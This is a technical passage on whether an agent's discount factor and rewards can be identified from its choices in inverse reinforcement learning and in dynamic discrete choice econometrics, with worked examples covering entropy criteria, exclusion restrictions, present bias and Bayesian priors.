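In the three-path example with true values w = 1 and γ = 0.1, the maximum entropy at γ = 0.1 is 0.987. At γ = 1, entering node 3 is worth the same on either move, so the model must give the first two paths equal probability. Their observed total probability is 0.793, so the three path probabilities are 0.396, 0.396 and 0.207, with an entropy of 1.060. No γ between 0 and 1 gives a higher entropy. The principle would therefore select γ = 1, or no discounting, for an agent whose true γ is 0.1, because the model at γ = 1 cannot represent the agent's clear preference for the direct path.

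Maximising entropy over γ can also lead back to the zero reward. For the agent that reaches node 3 on more than 90% of its trips, the zero reward was the best fit at γ = 0.1. The maximum-entropy distribution there is uniform, which gives the highest entropy possible for three paths, so an analyst using this method would choose γ = 0.1 and conclude that the agent has no preferences.

Causal entropy has the same problem. For the stationary agent, the discounted causal entropy at each γ is the last column of the table with the sign reversed, so it rises from 0.608 at γ = 0 to 0.829 at γ = 0.9. Maximising it favours the most patient explanation on offer, while maximising the discounted likelihood favours the least patient one, and neither preference has anything to do with the agent. (With several agents whose discount factors differ, the usual duality between entropy and likelihood can fail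 as well.)

### Does the trajectory likelihood assume a myopic agent?

Cao and colleagues go further, arguing that many IRL methods tacitly assume a myopic agent. Under the undiscounted trajectory law, a path's probability is proportional to the product of its transition probabilities and the exponential of its total reward. They compare this law with a soft-optimal agent's policy and argue that it implicitly makes π(a|s) proportional to exp(r(s,a)), as if the value of the future were the same in every state.

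This claim is too strong when transitions are deterministic. A myopic agent with w = 1 would move from node 1 to node 3 with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%. The undiscounted trajectory law gives 42%, because it accounts for the agent's option to collect the reward one move later. Cao and colleagues similarly note in their appendix that the law is consistent with a soft-optimal agent when transitions are deterministic.

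The criticism is stronger when transitions are random, because the law then exaggerates the chance of lucky outcomes. The model can reproduce the true transition probabilities only if the states an action might lead to all have equally good futures. Cao and colleagues show that if the analyst allows rewards flexible enough to achieve this, the best-fitting reward is Q − V, the agent's advantage, apart from a constant at each step. It equals the true reward only if the true value of the future doesn't vary between states. They warn that such a reward may not carry over to agents who face different transition probabilities.

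With flexible rewards, the law therefore always allows a solution that a myopic agent could have produced, though it doesn't require the agent to be myopic. For a stationary agent at temperature 1, the advantage is log π(a|s). If we use this as the reward and set γ = 1, the exponential of a path's total reward is the product of its action probabilities. Every path then gets its true probability and Z = 1, so no other parameters can fit better. If the agent meets the same choices early and late in its trips, a smaller γ generally fits worse, because it implies that the agent's choice probabilities change during a trip when they don't.

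An analyst who fits γ together with a flexible reward would therefore tend to report γ = 1 for any stationary agent, however impatient. An agent that ignored the future would act the same way under the fitted reward. Giwa and Lee's search can return other values because their linear rewards are less flexible. In the three-node example, where the reward had a single weight, the same likelihood gave γ = 0.42 for the stationary agent. The two estimates differ because of the analyst's restrictions on the reward, since the agent's behaviour is the same in both cases.

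## Why one agent's policy can leave the discount factor undetermined

If an analyst knows a soft-optimal agent's policy exactly and puts no restrictions on the reward, every discount factor below 1 fits the policy perfectly, each with its own family of rewards. Cao and colleagues give a formula for these families. Economists had reached much the same result decades earlier.

### One reward for every choice of values

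The theorem starts from any policy π that gives every action a positive probability. Choose any γ from 0 up to (but not including) 1, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward then makes π the soft-optimal policy and gives every state s the value v(s):

$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

To see why it works, suppose for the moment that the states really have the values v. The action value Q is f plus the discounted value of the next state, which cancels the last term and leaves Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). The soft Bellman equation then gives

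$$\lambda\log\sum_a\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)=v(s)+\lambda\log\sum_a\pi(a|s)=v(s)$$

because the probabilities add up to one. So v satisfies the equation, and the action probabilities exp((Q − v)/λ) are equal to π.

The remaining step is to show that no other function V satisfies the equation for the same reward. Let g = (V − v)/λ. Cao and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to show that, in the state where g is lowest, g is at least γ times a weighted average of g over the next states. That average can't be below the minimum of g, so min g ≥ γ min g, and since γ is below 1, the minimum can't be negative. Similarly, the maximum can't be positive. So g is zero everywhere and V = v.

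Any soft-optimal agent satisfies λ log π = Q − V. Writing out Q and solving for the reward gives the same formula, so the reward is unique.

The analyst therefore cannot infer from the policy how good the states are. The simplest choice is v = 0, which gives the reward λ log π(a|s) at every γ. Under this reward, the agent's expected value, including the entropy bonus, is zero in every state, so the discount factor does not affect its policy. This reward is the soft-optimal counterpart of the observed-action reward and an equally poor account of what the agent wants.

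Less contrived rewards also work. If the true reward is r, the true discount factor is γ and the true values are V, an analyst who assumes γ′ can keep the same values and use

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+(\gamma-\gamma')\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

When γ′ is lower than γ, the formula raises the immediate reward by the amount of future value lost to heavier discounting. In the four-state example, node 2 is worth 3 to the patient agent with γ = 0.9. For γ′ = 0.1, the formula adds 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to the reward for moving to node 2, raising it from −1 to 1.4. The detour is then worth 1.4 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.7, the same as with γ = 0.9 and the original reward.

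If the analyst knows both γ and λ, the reward is much less ambiguous than for a hard-optimal agent. Any two rewards that fit the policy then differ, on average over the next states, by a potential-based shaping term. More data can reduce the ambiguity further. For instance, Cao and colleagues show that observing a second agent with the same reward but a different, known discount factor is often enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

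### A flat likelihood

Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n entries of the reward free, one per state.

Zheng's model of the solo monkeys has 80 states with five possible moves in each. An unrestricted reward would have 400 entries, but the policy would provide only 320 independent numbers, leaving 80 degrees of freedom. One of these only adds a constant to every reward. An unknown discount factor γ adds another degree of freedom. Zheng's analysis avoided most of this freedom by describing the reward with only a few weights.

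The same freedom makes the policy likelihood useless for choosing γ. No policy can make a record more probable than one whose action probabilities equal the observed frequencies in every state. By the theorem, some reward produces that policy at every γ below 1. If the analyst finds the best reward at each γ and plots the resulting likelihood, the curve is exactly flat, whether the record contains ten trips or ten million. (If the agent never took some action, no finite reward fits best, but the likelihood can get arbitrarily close to the same upper limit at every γ.)

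A prior probability distribution on the reward produces an estimate of γ, but the estimate depends on the prior even with unlimited data. Suppose an observer of the four-state agent initially considers γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.1 equally likely. After enough trips, she is left with the two explanations from before, a patient agent with a payoff of 3 and an impatient one with a payoff of 27.

If her prior for the payoff is an exponential distribution with mean 3, she concludes that γ = 0.9 is about 330 times as likely as γ = 0.1. If the mean is 30, she concludes that γ = 0.1 is about four times as likely as γ = 0.9. Watching more trips would not change either conclusion.

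### Rewards that depend only on the state

The rewards in the theorem can depend on the action, and one might suspect that this is what makes them so flexible. If the reward depends only on the state, many policies fit no reward at all. Let (T_a v)(s) be the average of v over the next states after action a in state s, and let a₀ be any fixed action. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward can explain a policy exactly when some v satisfies

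$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a_0|s)}=\gamma\big[(T_a v)(s)-(T_{a_0}v)(s)\big]\quad\text{for all }s\text{ and }a$$

Requiring the reward to depend only on the state often removes the ambiguity in the reward when γ is known. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. Cao and colleagues prove that, with deterministic transitions, the policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked.

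γ and v appear in the condition only as a product. Cao and colleagues treat γ as known. The derivation below extends their argument to unknown γ.

Let r(s) be the true reward and V the true value function, and define u = γV. Since the reward is the same for every action, it cancels out of the choice probabilities, which become

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{\exp\big((T_a u)(s)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_b\exp\big((T_b u)(s)/\lambda\big)}$$

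The policy depends on the reward and the discount factor only through u. Now take any other discount factor γ′ strictly between 0 and 1, and define

$$r'(s)=\frac{u(s)}{\gamma'}-\lambda\log\sum_a\exp\big((T_a u)(s)/\lambda\big)$$

We can check that V′ = u/γ′ is the value function for this reward. Since γ′V′ = u, the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation is

$$r'(s)+\lambda\log\sum_a\exp\big(\gamma'(T_aV')(s)/\lambda\big)=r'(s)+\lambda\log\sum_a\exp\big((T_a u)(s)/\lambda\big)=\frac{u(s)}{\gamma'}=V'(s)$$

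The equation has only one solution, so V′ is the value function. The new agent has the same u as the old one, and therefore the same policy. Subtracting the soft Bellman equation for r from the one for r′ gives a simpler form:

$$r'(s)=r(s)+\Big(\frac{\gamma}{\gamma'}-1\Big)V(s)$$

An analyst who assumes too low a γ will infer that the agent is rewarded for being in states that merely lead to something good. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state rules out only γ = 0, and only if the agent does not choose actions uniformly at random.

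An agent in a corridor of three rooms can stay or move to an adjacent room at each step. It receives a reward of 1 per step in room 3 and nothing in the other rooms. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the agent moves from room 1 to room 2 with probability 0.70, moves from room 2 to room 3 with probability 0.60, and stays in room 3 with probability 0.69. Each row of the next table reproduces this policy exactly. Room 1 has a reward of zero in every row, since adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change the agent's behavior. The last column gives the predicted probability of moving from room 1 to room 2 if someone locks room 3 while the agent is outside it.

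| Assumed γ | Reward in room 1 | Reward in room 2 | Reward in room 3 | Move to room 2 with room 3 locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | −0.08 | 0.84 | 48% |
| 0.9 (true) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.74 | 2.44 | 59% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 7.4 | 15.4 | 68% |

Once room 3 is locked, the real agent has no reason to prefer room 2, but an analyst who assumed γ = 0.1 would expect it to keep going to room 2 about two-thirds of the time. Locking the door would therefore give evidence about γ that the original policy does not, as long as the agent knew about the lock and had time to adjust its policy.

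The policy in the corridor depends only on two differences in u, so it cannot determine all three unknowns, which are γ and two differences in reward. Counting equations would be misleading here, because the policy consists of four independent numbers and so appears to give four equations for three unknowns.

### Separate weights under the trajectory likelihood

The trajectory likelihood can also leave γ undetermined. In the three-path example, it determined γ only because both ways into node 3 shared a weight. With separate weights, w₁ from node 1 and w₂ from node 2, the path frequencies determine w₁ = 1 and the product γw₂ = 0.1, but not γ and w₂ separately. An agent with γ = 0.1 and w₂ = 1 takes the three paths exactly as often as one with γ = 0.9 and w₂ = 1/9.

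Longer trips can remove this ambiguity. With three moves, the agent can go to node 2, return to node 1 and then enter node 3. This late entry is worth γ²w₁. The weight w₁ then appears at two different delays, so comparing the frequencies of the two paths determines γ. The late entry's effect is hard to detect when γ is small. If w₁ = w₂ = 1 and γ = 0.1, it adds only 0.01 to the log-odds of its path, and an analyst would need about 900,000 trips for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level.

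The comparison also depends on the trajectory likelihood's assumption that the agent's preferences weaken relative to its randomness during the trip. For the stationary agent that enters node 3 with probability 0.704 on every move, the three-move formula gives γ = 0.51 regardless of the agent's real discount factor. The estimate was 0.42 on two-move trips with a shared weight.

### Dynamic discrete choice

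Economists knew long before Cao and colleagues that an agent's choices alone do not reveal its discount factor. The same ambiguity exists in economists' dynamic discrete choice models, where hidden shocks to the payoffs replace the entropy bonus. *Joint analysis of the discount factor and payoff parameters in dynamic discrete choice models* (Komarova, Sanches and colleagues, 2018) credits Charles Manski with pointing out in 1993 that the discount factor and an unrestricted payoff function can't both be identified. *Structural estimation of Markov decision processes* (Rust, 1994) states the general result that these models are not identified.

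Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out what an analyst would have to assume to recover an agent's payoffs from its choice probabilities. Their agent chooses among K alternatives in each of two periods. It knows the true transition probabilities, and its shocks are independent across the two periods, given the observed state and choice. The analyst has to assume the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the payoffs of one reference alternative, both now and in the future. Whatever the analyst assumes for these, exactly one set of payoffs for the other alternatives fits the data.

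The proof uses an inversion due to Hotz and Miller. Once the analyst fixes the distribution of the shocks, the choice probabilities determine how much more each alternative is worth than the reference alternative K. With Gumbel shocks at scale 1, the difference is log π(a|s) − log π(K|s). The Bellman equation splits this difference into current payoffs and discounted future values. The analyst can calculate the future part from the assumed quantities and subtract it to get the current payoff. A different discount factor changes the future part and therefore the current payoff, but there are always current payoffs that fit the same choice probabilities.

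Magnac and Thesmar describe an argument by Manski that any dynamic model has an observationally equivalent static model, which has a discount factor of zero. In the soft-optimal notation, the static model's reward is λ log π(a|s).

The payoffs of the reference alternative play the same role as v in Cao and colleagues' theorem. If the reward for one action is known to be zero in every state, the formula for f becomes an equation for v with exactly one solution at each γ. So this common assumption removes the n free numbers but leaves γ free. This is why the stationary agent's policy in the three-node example was consistent with exactly one weight w at each γ.

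Magnac and Thesmar also examine two assumptions that economists often make. One is that some choice, such as retirement, is final and leaves the agent with no more decisions. The other is that the analyst knows the value of some alternatives at a last date. They find that neither assumption solves the problem, although an analyst can sometimes test either one against the data. Persistent differences between people that the analyst can't observe make the problem worse. With two hidden types of agent, the behaviour of one type can be almost arbitrary, because the other type's behaviour can offset it in the observed averages.

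Knowing more about the shocks would not by itself determine the discount factor, but knowing less makes the problem worse. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, describe work by Norets and Tang on models whose payoffs follow a known formula with a few unknown parameters. In these models, the formula can identify the discount factor if the analyst also knows the shock distribution. But if the analyst assumes little more than that the shocks are continuous and independent over time given the observed state and choice, every discount factor between 0 and 1 is possible.

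Abbring and Daljord also conclude from Magnac and Thesmar's result that no data on states and choices could refute the unrestricted model, since it can reproduce any choice probabilities. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the agent maximises discounted reward, let alone that the assumed discount factor is right.

Komarova and colleagues report that most econometric studies deal with this by taking the discount factor as known, and Abbring and Daljord mention 0.95 as a typical value. Other studies often assume a convenient formula for the payoffs instead. Abbring and Daljord object that these approaches often lack an economic justification, and cite evidence that estimated discount factors vary substantially between populations and kinds of choice. Fixing γ at 0.95 is therefore hard to defend in a study that predicts, for example, how people will respond to a delayed subsidy.

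### Selecting one reward when γ is known

Some recent machine learning papers add a rule for choosing among the many rewards that fit. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) first extend Cao and colleagues' formula to continuous states. They then choose the v that minimizes the reward's mean square, weighting each state and action by how often the agent visits it in the long run. This least-squares reward is unique for each γ below 1. They describe it as a canonical representative of the rewards that fit, rather than as the true reward.

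For example, suppose an agent can choose either of two rooms at every step and earns 1 for each step it spends in room B. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, it chooses room B 71% of the time. Apart from a constant, the least-squares reward at the correct γ is 0.45 for being in room B plus 0.50 for choosing to go there next. This reward reproduces the policy exactly, but it wrongly implies that the agent values the act of choosing room B.

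The main contribution of Belomestny and colleagues is statistical. They estimate the policy from a single long record of length N and prove that the resulting reward converges to the least-squares reward. The rate of convergence depends on how smoothly Q varies with the state. If two numbers describe the state and Q has a smoothness of 2 (roughly, two bounded derivatives), the squared error falls as N^(−2/3), up to logarithmic factors. A record a thousand times as long makes the squared error about a hundred times smaller. They also prove that no method can achieve a faster rate in N for a closely related family of rewards.

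All of these results take γ and λ as given, so they don't help determine γ. An analyst who supplies the wrong γ gets a reward estimate that converges just as reliably, but to the wrong target. The choice of γ also matters when the analyst has to approximate the transition probabilities, because the bound on the resulting error contains a factor of γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99.

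Extending the rule to choose the γ whose least-squares reward is smallest would not reliably recover the agent's γ. In the two-room example, the mean square of that reward is proportional to 1/(1 + γ²), so the extended rule would pick the largest γ allowed, however often the agent chose room B. More generally, any rule that uses only the policy and the transition probabilities must give the same γ to every agent with that policy, so if a patient and an impatient agent behave identically, it must be wrong about at least one of them.

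Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, study agents that act for a fixed number of steps and whose rewards may change over time. This adds even more freedom, because v can differ at every step. They consider two ways to choose a reward. The first is to find the reward that changes the fewest times. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each period of constant reward until no single reward can explain the behaviour, then starts a new period. They prove that this greedy procedure finds the minimum number of changes in polynomial time. The second is to find the smallest number of features whose weighted sums can produce the rewards at all steps. That problem is harder, so they solve an approximate, convex version.

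Shehab and colleagues also treat γ as part of the known model, but their preference for constant rewards could provide information about γ, unlike the least-squares rule. Suppose the agent in the three-room corridor has γ = 0.9 and makes only three moves. From room 1, it goes to room 2 with probability 0.65 on the first move, 0.59 on the second and 0.50 on the last. At the true γ, a constant reward fits all three policies. At γ = 0.1, any constant reward that fits the last two policies gives a probability of 0.60 for the first move instead of 0.65, so the reward has to change at least once. An analyst who was confident that the agent's reward had stayed constant could therefore reject γ = 0.1.

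This evidence comes from how the agent's choices change as the end approaches, so it isn't available for an agent with a stationary policy. Two moves would not have been enough either, because γ and the values would again have appeared only as a product. The search for the fewest features may provide similar evidence, but it lets the weights change at every step, which makes it easier for a wrong γ to fit the agent's choices. Magnac and Thesmar make a related point about models with more than two periods, where they treat stationarity over time as a special case of an exclusion restriction. They show that such a restriction can determine the discount factor if the analyst knows the distribution of the shocks.

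## Restrictions on the reward that determine the discount factor

A preference for constant rewards is one restriction that can make a single agent's choices informative about γ. A more common restriction in IRL is to write the reward as a weighted sum of a few features. Explaining the same choices with a different γ requires a particular change to the reward, which such a sum usually can't produce.

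### A few features for many states

With a state-only reward, the policy depends only on u = γV, so the reward that fits at each γ is

$$r(s)=\frac{u(s)}{\gamma}-L(s),\qquad L(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a\exp\big((T_au)(s)/\lambda\big)$$

where (T_a u)(s) is again the average of u over the next states after action a. The argument below is a short derivation from this formula, not a published theorem.

It requires that the policy determine u up to a constant. For every state and action, take the row of transition probabilities after that action and subtract the row after some fixed action a₀. The log-odds between the two actions equal this difference times u, divided by λ. With n states, the policy therefore determines u up to a constant exactly when the stacked rows have rank n − 1. (The constant is harmless, because adding it to u only adds a constant to r.)

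Now suppose that the reward is a constant plus a weighted sum of features. Let M be the matrix that takes a list of numbers, one per state, and removes whatever the constant and the features can reproduce, like a regression that keeps only the residuals. The true reward has no residuals, so Mr = 0 and

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\,Mu=ML$$

The analyst can calculate u and L from the policy, so the only unknown is 1/γ. The equation is linear in 1/γ, so it has at most one solution unless Mu = 0, in which case ML must also be zero and every γ fits.

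In the three-room corridor, suppose the analyst assumes that rooms 1 and 2 pay the same and gives room 3 a weight of its own. The equation becomes u₂ − u₁ = γ(L₂ − L₁), and both differences follow from the choice probabilities. Writing π(j|i) for the probability of going from room i to room j,

$$\gamma=\frac{\log\big(\pi(2|1)/\pi(1|1)\big)}{\log\big(\pi(2|1)/\pi(2|2)\big)}=\frac{\log(0.697/0.303)}{\log(0.697/0.276)}\approx0.90$$

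This is the true value. Other discount factors can reproduce the policy only if room 2 has a different reward from room 1, which the single weight doesn't allow. Estimating γ precisely still takes a fair amount of data. The standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate is about 0.06 with 1,000 observed choices in each room and about 0.2 with 100.

Mu vanishes when the agent's values are a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which can easily happen. Suppose a diner cares about price and quality, and chooses among the same fifty restaurants every evening, wherever she ate the night before. Since she always has the same options, L is the same in every state, and V is the reward plus a constant. From her choices we can learn only γ times each weight, even though there are fifty states and only two features. In Zheng's monkey study, γ and the weight on food were nearly as interchangeable,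 so having many more states than weights doesn't guarantee a good estimate.

### What a missing feature does

The estimate is only as good as the list of features. Suppose the true reward also contains a part q that the analyst has left out. If the analyst fits 1/γ by least squares, the result is

$$\frac{1}{\hat\gamma}=\frac{1}{\gamma}-\frac{Mu\cdot Mq}{Mu\cdot Mu}$$

If the missing reward tends to be high where the agent's values are high, the agent looks more patient than it is.

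The bias can be large. In the corridor, an agent with γ = 0.5 and rewards of 0, 0.74 and 2.44 behaves exactly like an agent with γ = 0.9 and rewards of 0, 0 and 1. An analyst who wrongly assumes that rooms 1 and 2 give the same reward will estimate γ = 0.9 for both agents. The estimate is also 0.90 for an agent with γ = 0.81 and rewards of 0, 0.10 and 1.19, even though the omitted reward in room 2 is less than a tenth of the reward in room 3.

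More states can help expose such mistakes. If the features leave residuals in several independent directions, Mu and ML must be proportional, which they usually aren't if the list of features is wrong. The corridor has only one such direction, so the estimate fits perfectly even when it is wrong.

Economists have a more general result for rewards that can also depend on actions. Komarova and colleagues show that the discount factor is generically identified together with the payoff parameters. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) explains that the result applies to payoffs that are linear in the parameters, and that the proof also provides a two-step estimator. "Generically" means that the exceptions are a negligible fraction of all possible models, but they could include the model an analyst cares about. Abbring and Daljord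 raise this concern about a similar conjecture of their own, citing a result on another economic model in which identification fails only in a special case, but one that most applied work uses.

### Equal rewards now, different futures

An exclusion restriction requires less knowledge of the reward than a full list of its features does. It assumes only that an action yields the same immediate reward in two states with different future prospects. If the agent behaves differently in the two states, that suggests it takes future rewards into account.

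Abbring and Daljord illustrate this with a simplified model of women's work decisions. A woman is a novice, learning or seasoned, and in each period she either works or shirks. Working gives her a reward of −0.5 if she is a novice or learning and 0.5 if she is seasoned, while shirking always gives zero. Work raises her experience by one level with probability 0.75 until she is seasoned, and shirking lowers it by one level with probability 0.5 unless she is a novice.

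If she ignored the future, she would work 38% of the time both as a novice and while learning. With γ = 0.8, she works 44% of the time as a novice and 56% while learning. She works more while learning because she is one step from better pay and could lose the experience she has gained. The immediate reward is the same in both states, so it can't explain the difference.

To turn the gap into an estimate of γ, the analyst needs a reference action K, such as shirking, whose reward is zero in every state. With λ = 1, the soft Bellman equations give V(s) = Q(s,K) + m(s), where m(s) = −log π(K|s) is known from the agent's behaviour. Since K pays nothing, its action value is just the discounted average of V over the next states. Let P_K be the matrix of transition probabilities after K. Then V = m + γP_K V, so

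$$V=(I-\gamma P_K)^{-1}m$$

Every state's value is now a known function of γ. For any other action k, the log-odds against K are its immediate reward plus γ times the difference in expected V. Writing this for states s₁ and s₂ and subtracting cancels the two equal rewards, which leaves Abbring and Daljord's moment condition:

$$\log\frac{\pi(k|s_1)}{\pi(K|s_1)}-\log\frac{\pi(k|s_2)}{\pi(K|s_2)}=\gamma\,\Delta\,(I-\gamma P_K)^{-1}m$$

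$$\Delta=P_k(s_1)-P_K(s_1)-P_k(s_2)+P_K(s_2)$$

Here P_k(s) is the row of next-state probabilities after action k in state s. The row Δ measures how much more the choice between k and K affects the next state in s₁ than in s₂. The left side is the observed gap in behaviour, and γ is the only unknown on the right.

In the work example, the observed gap is 0.49. The right side of the equation is about 0.21 at γ = 0.5, 0.49 at γ = 0.8 and 0.65 at γ = 0.9. Because the right side always increases with γ, only γ = 0.8 matches the observed gap, and the analyst can recover it without knowing what work pays at any level of experience.

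For example, in the American drug insurance data that Finkelstein and colleagues studied, patients paid 25% of their drug costs until their total for the year reached $2,510, and then paid the full cost up to $5,726. Late in the year, a patient who has spent $1,000 and one who has spent $2,400 both pay 25% for the next prescription, but the second is closer to paying full price. Only a forward-looking patient would buy less for that reason. The weakness of this comparison is that it assumes the prescription is worth the same to both patients. People who have spent more may be sicker and need the drug more, which could make forward-looking patients look short-sighted.

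### Several discount factors can fit

Many economists assumed that one exclusion restriction would be enough to determine the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord prove that it generally isn't. Expanding the inverse turns the right side of the moment condition into a power series in γ:

$$\gamma\,\Delta m+\gamma^2\,\Delta P_Km+\gamma^3\,\Delta P_K^2m+\dots$$

Such a function can rise and fall, so it can equal the observed gap at several values of γ, but unless it is constant, those values are isolated. Abbring and Daljord show that if the observed gap or Δm is non-zero, only finitely many discount factors below any limit short of 1 are consistent with the data. Daljord, Abbring and Iskhakov later tightened this to at most n discount factors for a model with n states.

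One of Abbring and Daljord's examples has three states and two actions. The agent chooses action k 50% of the time in state 1, 49% in state 2 and 10% in state 3, and the analyst assumes that k gives the same reward in the first two states. The gap in log-odds between those two states is 0.04. The right side of the condition rises to about 0.07 near γ = 0.75 and then falls, so it equals 0.04 at both γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95.

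The impatient solution has a reward of about 0.08 for action k in states 1 and 2, and the patient one has a reward of about 0.28. In the impatient solution, the agent cares little about a large difference in future prospects, while in the patient one it cares a lot about a small difference.

There may also be no γ that satisfies an exclusion restriction. If the agent chose k 48% of the time in state 2 instead of 49%, the gap would be 0.08, and no discount factor could explain it. The restriction is therefore testable, unlike a model with unrestricted rewards. The example also shows how sensitive the estimate can be, since an error of one percentage point in a choice probability can eliminate both solutions.

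### When the solution is unique

If choosing K in the next period erases the effects of the current choice, every term after γΔm vanishes. The right side is then linear in γ, so at most one γ fits as long as Δm isn't zero. John Rust's 1987 study of bus engines has this property. Replacing an engine resets its mileage to zero, so the manager's earlier choices no longer matter. If it takes ρ periods of choosing K to erase the effects, at most ρ values of γ fit.

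The solution is also unique if the right side always rises with γ. This holds if Δm, ΔP_K m, ΔP_K²m and so on are all nonnegative and at least one is positive. An analyst can check this condition from the choice and transition probabilities without knowing γ. The work example satisfies it.

Aguirregabiria and colleagues write that a model of firms entering and leaving a market allows two possible discount factors, but Abbring and Daljord give an entry model with only one. In their model, firms must pay to enter but can leave at no cost, and market conditions don't depend on the firms' choices. If entry were also free, a firm would only need to maximise its current profit in each period, so its choices would reveal nothing about γ, as in the diner's problem.

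Additional exclusion restrictions can remove false solutions. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, one restriction allows γ = 0.17 or 0.90 and another allows 0.07 or 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. This works less well with estimated choice probabilities. When Abbring and Daljord added errors too small to change any probability at two decimal places, the solutions became 0.16 and 0.91 for one restriction and 0.25 and 0.68 for the other, so no value satisfied both. They recommend reporting all the values that come close enough to satisfying both, here 0.10–0.28 and 0.79–0.91.

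Magnac and Thesmar proposed a different exclusion restriction that always makes the condition linear. It would give γ = 0.31 for the three-state example with two solutions. But it requires two states to have the same "current value", which is the value of choosing k now and K next minus the value of choosing K twice, with optimal choices afterwards in both cases. Abbring and Daljord point out that this quantity contains future rewards as well as current ones, so it is hard to justify assuming that it is equal in two states. They also found that applied papers often cite Magnac and Thesmar's result as if it were about equal immediate rewards.

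Time can also serve as the state, as it did for the agent with only three moves in the corridor. If rewards stay the same until a known last period, the number of solutions is again finite, with an upper limit that depends on how many periods are left.

All these methods require the reward for K to be zero, or at least constant, unless the analyst knows how it varies. This is plausible for a firm that stays out of a market, but it is less clear which action of a driver or a monkey would qualify.

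If the restriction is credible, Abbring and Daljord suggest first estimating γ from the moment condition and then estimating the rewards. That way, a mistaken formula for the rewards can't distort the estimate of γ.

### Present bias

Exclusion restrictions assume that a single γ describes the agent's patience, but describing a present-biased agent takes two parameters. In the usual model, the agent gives an immediate reward full weight and a reward t periods away the weight βδᵗ for t ≥ 1. Here δ is an ordinary discount factor, and a β below 1 further reduces the value of all delayed rewards.

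*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) extends the method to this case. The paper was posted in July 2025, but its text dates from May 2020. It assumes that agents are sophisticated, meaning that they correctly foresee their future bias.

The two unknown parameters, β and δ, require at least two exclusion restrictions. Each restriction gives a polynomial equation in β and δ, with coefficients that depend only on the choice and transition probabilities. If the equations have no common factor, a stationary model with n states has at most n² solutions. For agents with a known last period, the analyst needs data on at least three periods, because with two periods β and δ appear only as the product βδ.

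In practice, β and δ are hard to separate even when exact data would determine both. Abbring and colleagues simulated a three-period problem with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, and recovered both values from the exact choice probabilities. They then generated 100 data sets, apparently with a million agents in each. The estimates of βδ stayed fairly close to 0.4, but the separate estimates of β and δ were spread along the curve βδ = 0.4.

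An ordinary exponential model fitted to data from these agents gave a discount factor of 0.40. This correctly describes how the agents compare a reward now with one in the next period, but they discount by a factor of 0.5 between two consecutive future periods. An analyst using the estimate would therefore underestimate how much the agents care about later rewards when planning ahead.

The same paper describes an application to margarine purchases, based on earlier work by Daljord and colleagues. A shopper's immediate benefit from a brand depends on its price and on which brand she bought last, but not on the prices of rival brands. Rival prices help to predict future prices, which matter to a shopper who expects to become attached to the brand she buys. This argument provides 3,400 pairs of states with equal rewards. The earlier study found a weekly discount factor of 0.41, at which a benefit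 four weeks away keeps only about 3% of its value. It seems unlikely that people are this impatient about everything. They may not think ahead when they buy margarine, or the model may be wrong.

Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for more direct evidence of present bias in preference reversals. Richard Thaler's classic example is a person who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefers two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. People who anticipate such reversals may restrict their future options, for example by locking up their savings.

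### Other forms of discounting

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) allows almost any pattern of weights on later rewards. Skalse and Abate are especially interested in hyperbolic discounting, where a reward after t steps has the weight 1/(1 + kt), because behavioural research suggests that it fits people's behaviour better than γᵗ does.

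They give the example of someone deciding whether to buy a gym membership. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after exercising has a reward of 30. With k = 1, the plan to buy and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems better than going home. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and the person would rather go home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such changes of mind.

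A hard-optimal agent with these rewards and an exponential discount factor would never buy a membership and then go home, because going home immediately saves the fee. An analyst who assumes exponential discounting but lets the rewards vary would have to conclude that the person enjoys buying memberships.

What counts as optimal isn't obvious for someone whose preferences change over time, so Skalse and Abate define three models of behaviour that generalise soft-optimal choice. They prove that for agents who don't discount exponentially, IRL generally can't infer enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy. The models treat the discount function as known, so the result holds even if the analyst has the right one. The result assumes no restrictions on the reward, so it is compatible with the finding that exclusion restrictions can help with present-biased agents.

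### Priors

An analyst who doesn't want to rule out any rewards can make some of them less probable. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, starts with a prior probability distribution over rewards and updates it using the agent's choices. Adding a prior for γ is straightforward. If w stands for the reward weights and D for the recorded choices, the posterior distribution is

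$$p(w,\gamma\,|\,D)\;\propto\;p(w,\gamma)\prod_t\pi(a_t|s_t;w,\gamma)$$

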